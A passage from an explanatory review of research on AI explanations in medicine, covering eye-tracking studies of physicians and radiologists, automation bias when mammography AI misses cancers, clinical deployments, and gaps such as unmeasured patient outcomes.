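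Physicians also had little to gain from reading the explanations more closely. Each patient's explanations were the same whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe, so they could not reveal bad advice, and the unsafe doses were extreme enough for a trained physician to reject without help. A slightly wrong dose, with an explanation that reflected the mistake, would better test whether explanations help.

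The same experiment provides some evidence that looking at an explanation does not mean using it. Nagendran and colleagues calculated the weight of advice, or how far each physician moved towards the recommendation, and found no strong link between it and the number of fixations. Physicians also did not look more at the explanations they rated as more useful. They gave past cases the lowest rating (1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4), yet looked at them more than at any other explanation, relative to the space each took up on the screen. Past cases were also among the wordiest explanations, so physicians probably looked at them longer because they took longer to read.

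Chanda and colleagues compared dermatologists' eye fixations when they agreed with the AI and when they disagreed. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images of moles and melanomas with the AI's diagnosis alone, and later diagnosed the same images with explanations added. The table shows the average number of fixations per image.

| | Dermatologist agreed with the AI | Dermatologist disagreed |
|---|---|---|
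| AI advice alone | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| AI advice with explanation | 16.7 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists made more fixations when they disagreed with the AI, which is reassuring. But explanations added about as many fixations when they agreed (2.5) as when they disagreed (3.1). If dermatologists had used the explanations mainly to settle disagreements, the increase should have been much larger when they disagreed. When the AI was wrong, Chanda and colleagues found no significant difference in fixations between the phases with and without explanations. However, the dermatologists had already seen every image once, so the second time they may have looked less at the lesion and more at the explanation, a shift that total fixation counts would not show.

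Fixations lasted about 0.3 seconds on average, so the three more that dermatologists made with the explanations took about a second. Their balanced accuracy was 2.8 points higher than with the AI advice alone. That gain looks worth the extra time, although the order of the two phases may account for some of it.

### Mammograms with cancers that the AI missed

The clearest evidence of AI changing how radiologists search images comes from *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Radiology*, July 2026). The study tracked the eyes of ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They judged 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with commercial software from Lunit. The software scored suspicious areas out of 100 and marked only those that scored at least 10.

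These marks are AI advice more than explanations, because they show where the software found something suspicious but not why. The study is still relevant to explanations because it tested what happens when the software finds nothing to mark.

| Type of mammogram | Number | Change with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that the AI marked | 26 | Visual search did not change |
| Cancer that the AI missed | 14 | Median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% |
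| Normal, with false marks | 14 | Median specificity rose from 21% to 39% |
| Normal, without marks | 6 | Too few to be informative |

Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, a typical reader caught about ten unaided but only five or six when using it. A heatmap or rationale could not have prevented this, because systems normally explain only the findings they report.

Taib and colleagues suggest that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the cancer. On those mammograms, fixations fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. The difference was statistically significant, but over a 25-second reading it amounts to 11 fixations instead of 12, which can hardly explain why readers found only about half as many cancers. Readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it, or they may never have looked at it. An average rate can't distinguish these possibilities,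 so it would be more informative to count how often each reader fixated on the cancer itself.

Readers may have been following the AI on normal mammograms too, although the result there seems to support Taib and colleagues' conclusion that readers can dismiss false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without the AI, and two did so with it. The software had marked three areas but scored them 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. A radiologist could reasonably take such low scores as reassurance, even though the marks count as false alarms in the study.

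Both results could have another cause. Readers called fewer mammograms suspicious in the second session, both among the cancers the AI had missed and among the normal mammograms with false marks. All of them did the unaided session first, so they may have become more reluctant to recall women. This explanation would be unlikely if, in the second session, they still caught as many of the 26 cancers that the AI had marked. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) adds that the readers had little experience of AI and that the study used software from only one company.

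Other eye-tracking research presents the same habit more favorably. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, which the study describes as a more efficient search. According to *Sharper Screening AI Boosts Radiologist Accuracy and Focus*, their average reading time hardly changed (30.8 seconds with the AI and 29.4 without). Looking less at unmarked areas saves effort when the AI has marked the right place, but it risks missing a cancer the AI has not marked.

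Radiologists do not always narrow their search when software marks a lesion. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, radiologists found the lesion sooner when the software drew boxes, but they also looked at more of the lungs and took longer overall. Chest X-rays and mammograms require different searches, and a pilot study can't show whether narrowing or widening the search is more common.

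### Explanations in hospitals

Few studies have tested explanations on patients as they arrive. Ud Din and colleagues counted four among the 51 studies they reviewed. One of the four, a three-centre study of narrowing of the carotid arteries, reported significantly better diagnoses.

Reviewers cite an emergency department study as the counterexample. *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) describes how a San Diego hospital system gave physicians an AI tool for chest X-rays during the first wave of the pandemic. According to Ud Din and colleagues, 45 emergency physicians in the study saw Grad-CAM heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses.

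By contrast, Carlile and colleagues surveyed emergency physicians about 202 X-rays, and 20% of the responses said that the tool had affected the physician's decisions. The tool's coloured overlay showed the model's output, the probability of pneumonia in each part of the lungs, which the model had learned to predict from areas that radiologists had marked. The overlay was therefore AI advice in the form of a map, not a Grad-CAM heatmap.

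So the study is poor evidence that clinicians ignore explanations in practice. It is also poor evidence that the tool helped, because physicians reported the effect themselves and nobody compared their decisions with those of physicians without the tool. An effect in a fifth of cases seems plausible for a tool that often confirms what a physician already suspects.

Explanations in obstetric ultrasound have a more practical purpose. To estimate a fetus's weight, a clinician has to capture standard views of the head, abdomen and thigh bone, and a poor view makes the estimate less accurate. *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans* (2025) describes a model that assesses whether a view is good enough. Its explanations outline the anatomical landmarks, list which are present and suggest how to improve the image.

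Ud Din and colleagues report that 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged the outlines useful in 72.4% of cases and the other explanations useful in 75%. These ratings have the usual weaknesses and don't show that clinicians took better images or estimated weight more accurately. The explanations are unusually promising, though, because a clinician who reads that a landmark is missing can move the probe and immediately check whether it appears. A heatmap over a tumour doesn't allow that kind of check.

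When clinicians use such a model during a scan, an explanation that arrives late describes a view they have already moved on from, a problem that doesn't arise in studies with stored images. *Testing of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting* (2024) reports a pilot in which clinicians used a similar model on patients. Before the pilot, the researchers measured the delay their software setup added.

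In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), Kraft, Theissler and colleagues tested eight sleep specialists on their normal task, though not on patients in their care. The specialists looked for arousals, brief interruptions of sleep that show up in overnight recordings of brain waves and other signals. Each scored about 12 hours of recordings, some without AI and some with either an opaque AI or a transparent one that showed which signals had contributed most to each detection. They saw the AI's output either from the start or only when checking their finished work.

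When the specialists used the AI to check their work, their median performance at identifying individual arousals was about 30% better, in relative terms, with the transparent version than with the opaque one. Checking afterwards also made their total counts of arousals more accurate. But the transparent version and the checking step both took more time, and most participants preferred the faster option of having help from the start. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

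This is one of the better results for explanations, and it supports the advice that clinicians should commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Besides the small panel, it has two main weaknesses. First, Kraft and colleagues measured the gains over unaided scoring against the same clinical standard used to train the AI, so a specialist who accepted the AI's suggestions would tend to move towards the "right" answers. They also built a consensus from several specialists' annotations, which is a fairer test. Second, transparency included the AI's confidence scores and decision threshold as well as the explanation, and those may have helped more than the display of important signals.

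Researchers can also learn from clinicians at work by asking what they want explained. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a team that developed a tool to predict the risk of cerebral palsy in infants. The team first gave clinicians the prediction alone, to see what they would ask. The developers had expected questions about how the model worked, but the clinicians wanted to compare its prediction with their own judgement. The team then considered showing which parts of an infant's video had raised the predicted risk, so that clinicians could rewatch them and decide whether they agreed. Researchers would probably have missed this in a rating study, because participants can only rate the explanations they are given.

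### Why the laboratory and the clinic can differ

Like most reader studies, the one by Taib and colleagues included far more disease than a clinic sees, with cancer in 40 of its 60 mammograms. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), assumes that about 0.4% of women in a North American screening programme have breast cancer. At that rate, a radiologist would have to read about 10,000 mammograms to see 40 cancers. Wolfe notes that people miss more targets when targets are rarer, so radiologists may search less carefully in practice than in experiments.

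AI also makes mistakes much more often in these experiments than in practice. The software was wrong about 28 of the 60 mammograms. Suppose screening software misses a tenth of cancers, or four in 10,000 women, and radiologists' sensitivity for those four falls by 32 points, as it did in the study. Radiologists would then miss about one more cancer per 10,000 women because the AI did not flag it. A hospital would have to weigh that loss against the cancers that only the AI detected.

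Rare errors may also be harder to catch than frequent ones, because readers who have seen a thousand correct outputs in a row have little reason to check the next one. Sánchez explains that the 27 radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment first read ten mammograms with suggestions that were always right, which established the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 suggestions were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, while inexperienced ones rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. Months of mostly correct advice could build more trust than ten mammograms did.

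Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, wrote an editorial on the study by Taib and colleagues. According to Hall, she warns that even experienced radiologists might not notice that a software update has made an AI system worse, and she recommends that each hospital regularly test its system on a separate set of cases. Explanations are unlikely to replace such tests, because they would show clinicians one case at a time, and a small drop in accuracy is visible only across many cases.

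Time pressure could make clinicians rely on AI more or less than they do in experiments. A busy radiologist may accept advice without checking it, or may skip the explanation and keep their own answer. AuntMinnie reports that readers spent a median of 25 seconds on mammograms with no AI marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more. The marks may not have caused all of the delay, because mammograms with many suspicious areas are probably harder to read. If the marks did cause all of it, nine extra seconds on each of 100 such mammograms would add 15 minutes.

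Clinicians in experiments also face no complaints or lawsuits. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, with 12 deliberately wrong AI results in each of the last three. The wrong results influenced them less when they believed that nobody would keep the AI results on file. An explanation might add to the pressure to agree, since overruling a detailed rationale is harder to defend if the AI turns out to be right.

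### What nobody has measured

None of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed measured whether explanations affected patient outcomes. None followed clinicians over time, so it is unknown whether clinicians learn when to trust explanations, grow tired of reading them or lose some of their own skill. The 2026 eye-tracking studies of mammograms and chest X-rays don't fill these gaps, since both measured only readers' behaviour on a set of test cases.

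Researchers have followed other kinds of AI for longer. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings* describes a system that checked the quality of ultrasound images at 34 hospitals in Guizhou, China, for 36 months. The share of first-trimester scans that met the full standard rose from 39.5% to 82.1%, but the researchers had not established that better images led to better outcomes for babies. Neither this study nor the MASAI screening trial tested the effect of explanations.

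Testing whether explanations improve patient outcomes may be impractical in screening. Suppose 40 of every 10,000 women screened have cancer, radiologists with AI miss eight of those cancers, and an explanation would prevent one of the misses. A trial would need about 1.2 million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Such trials are more practical in emergency departments, where serious findings are common and doctors often learn within days whether a diagnosis was right.

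Studying how radiologists' use of explanations changes over months would cost much less. A hospital could show the same AI advice to all its radiologists, add the explanation on randomly chosen days, and log each radiologist's first answer, final answer and reading time, and whether they opened the explanation. After a year, researchers could check whether radiologists still opened the explanations, and whether those who did were better at rejecting wrong advice.
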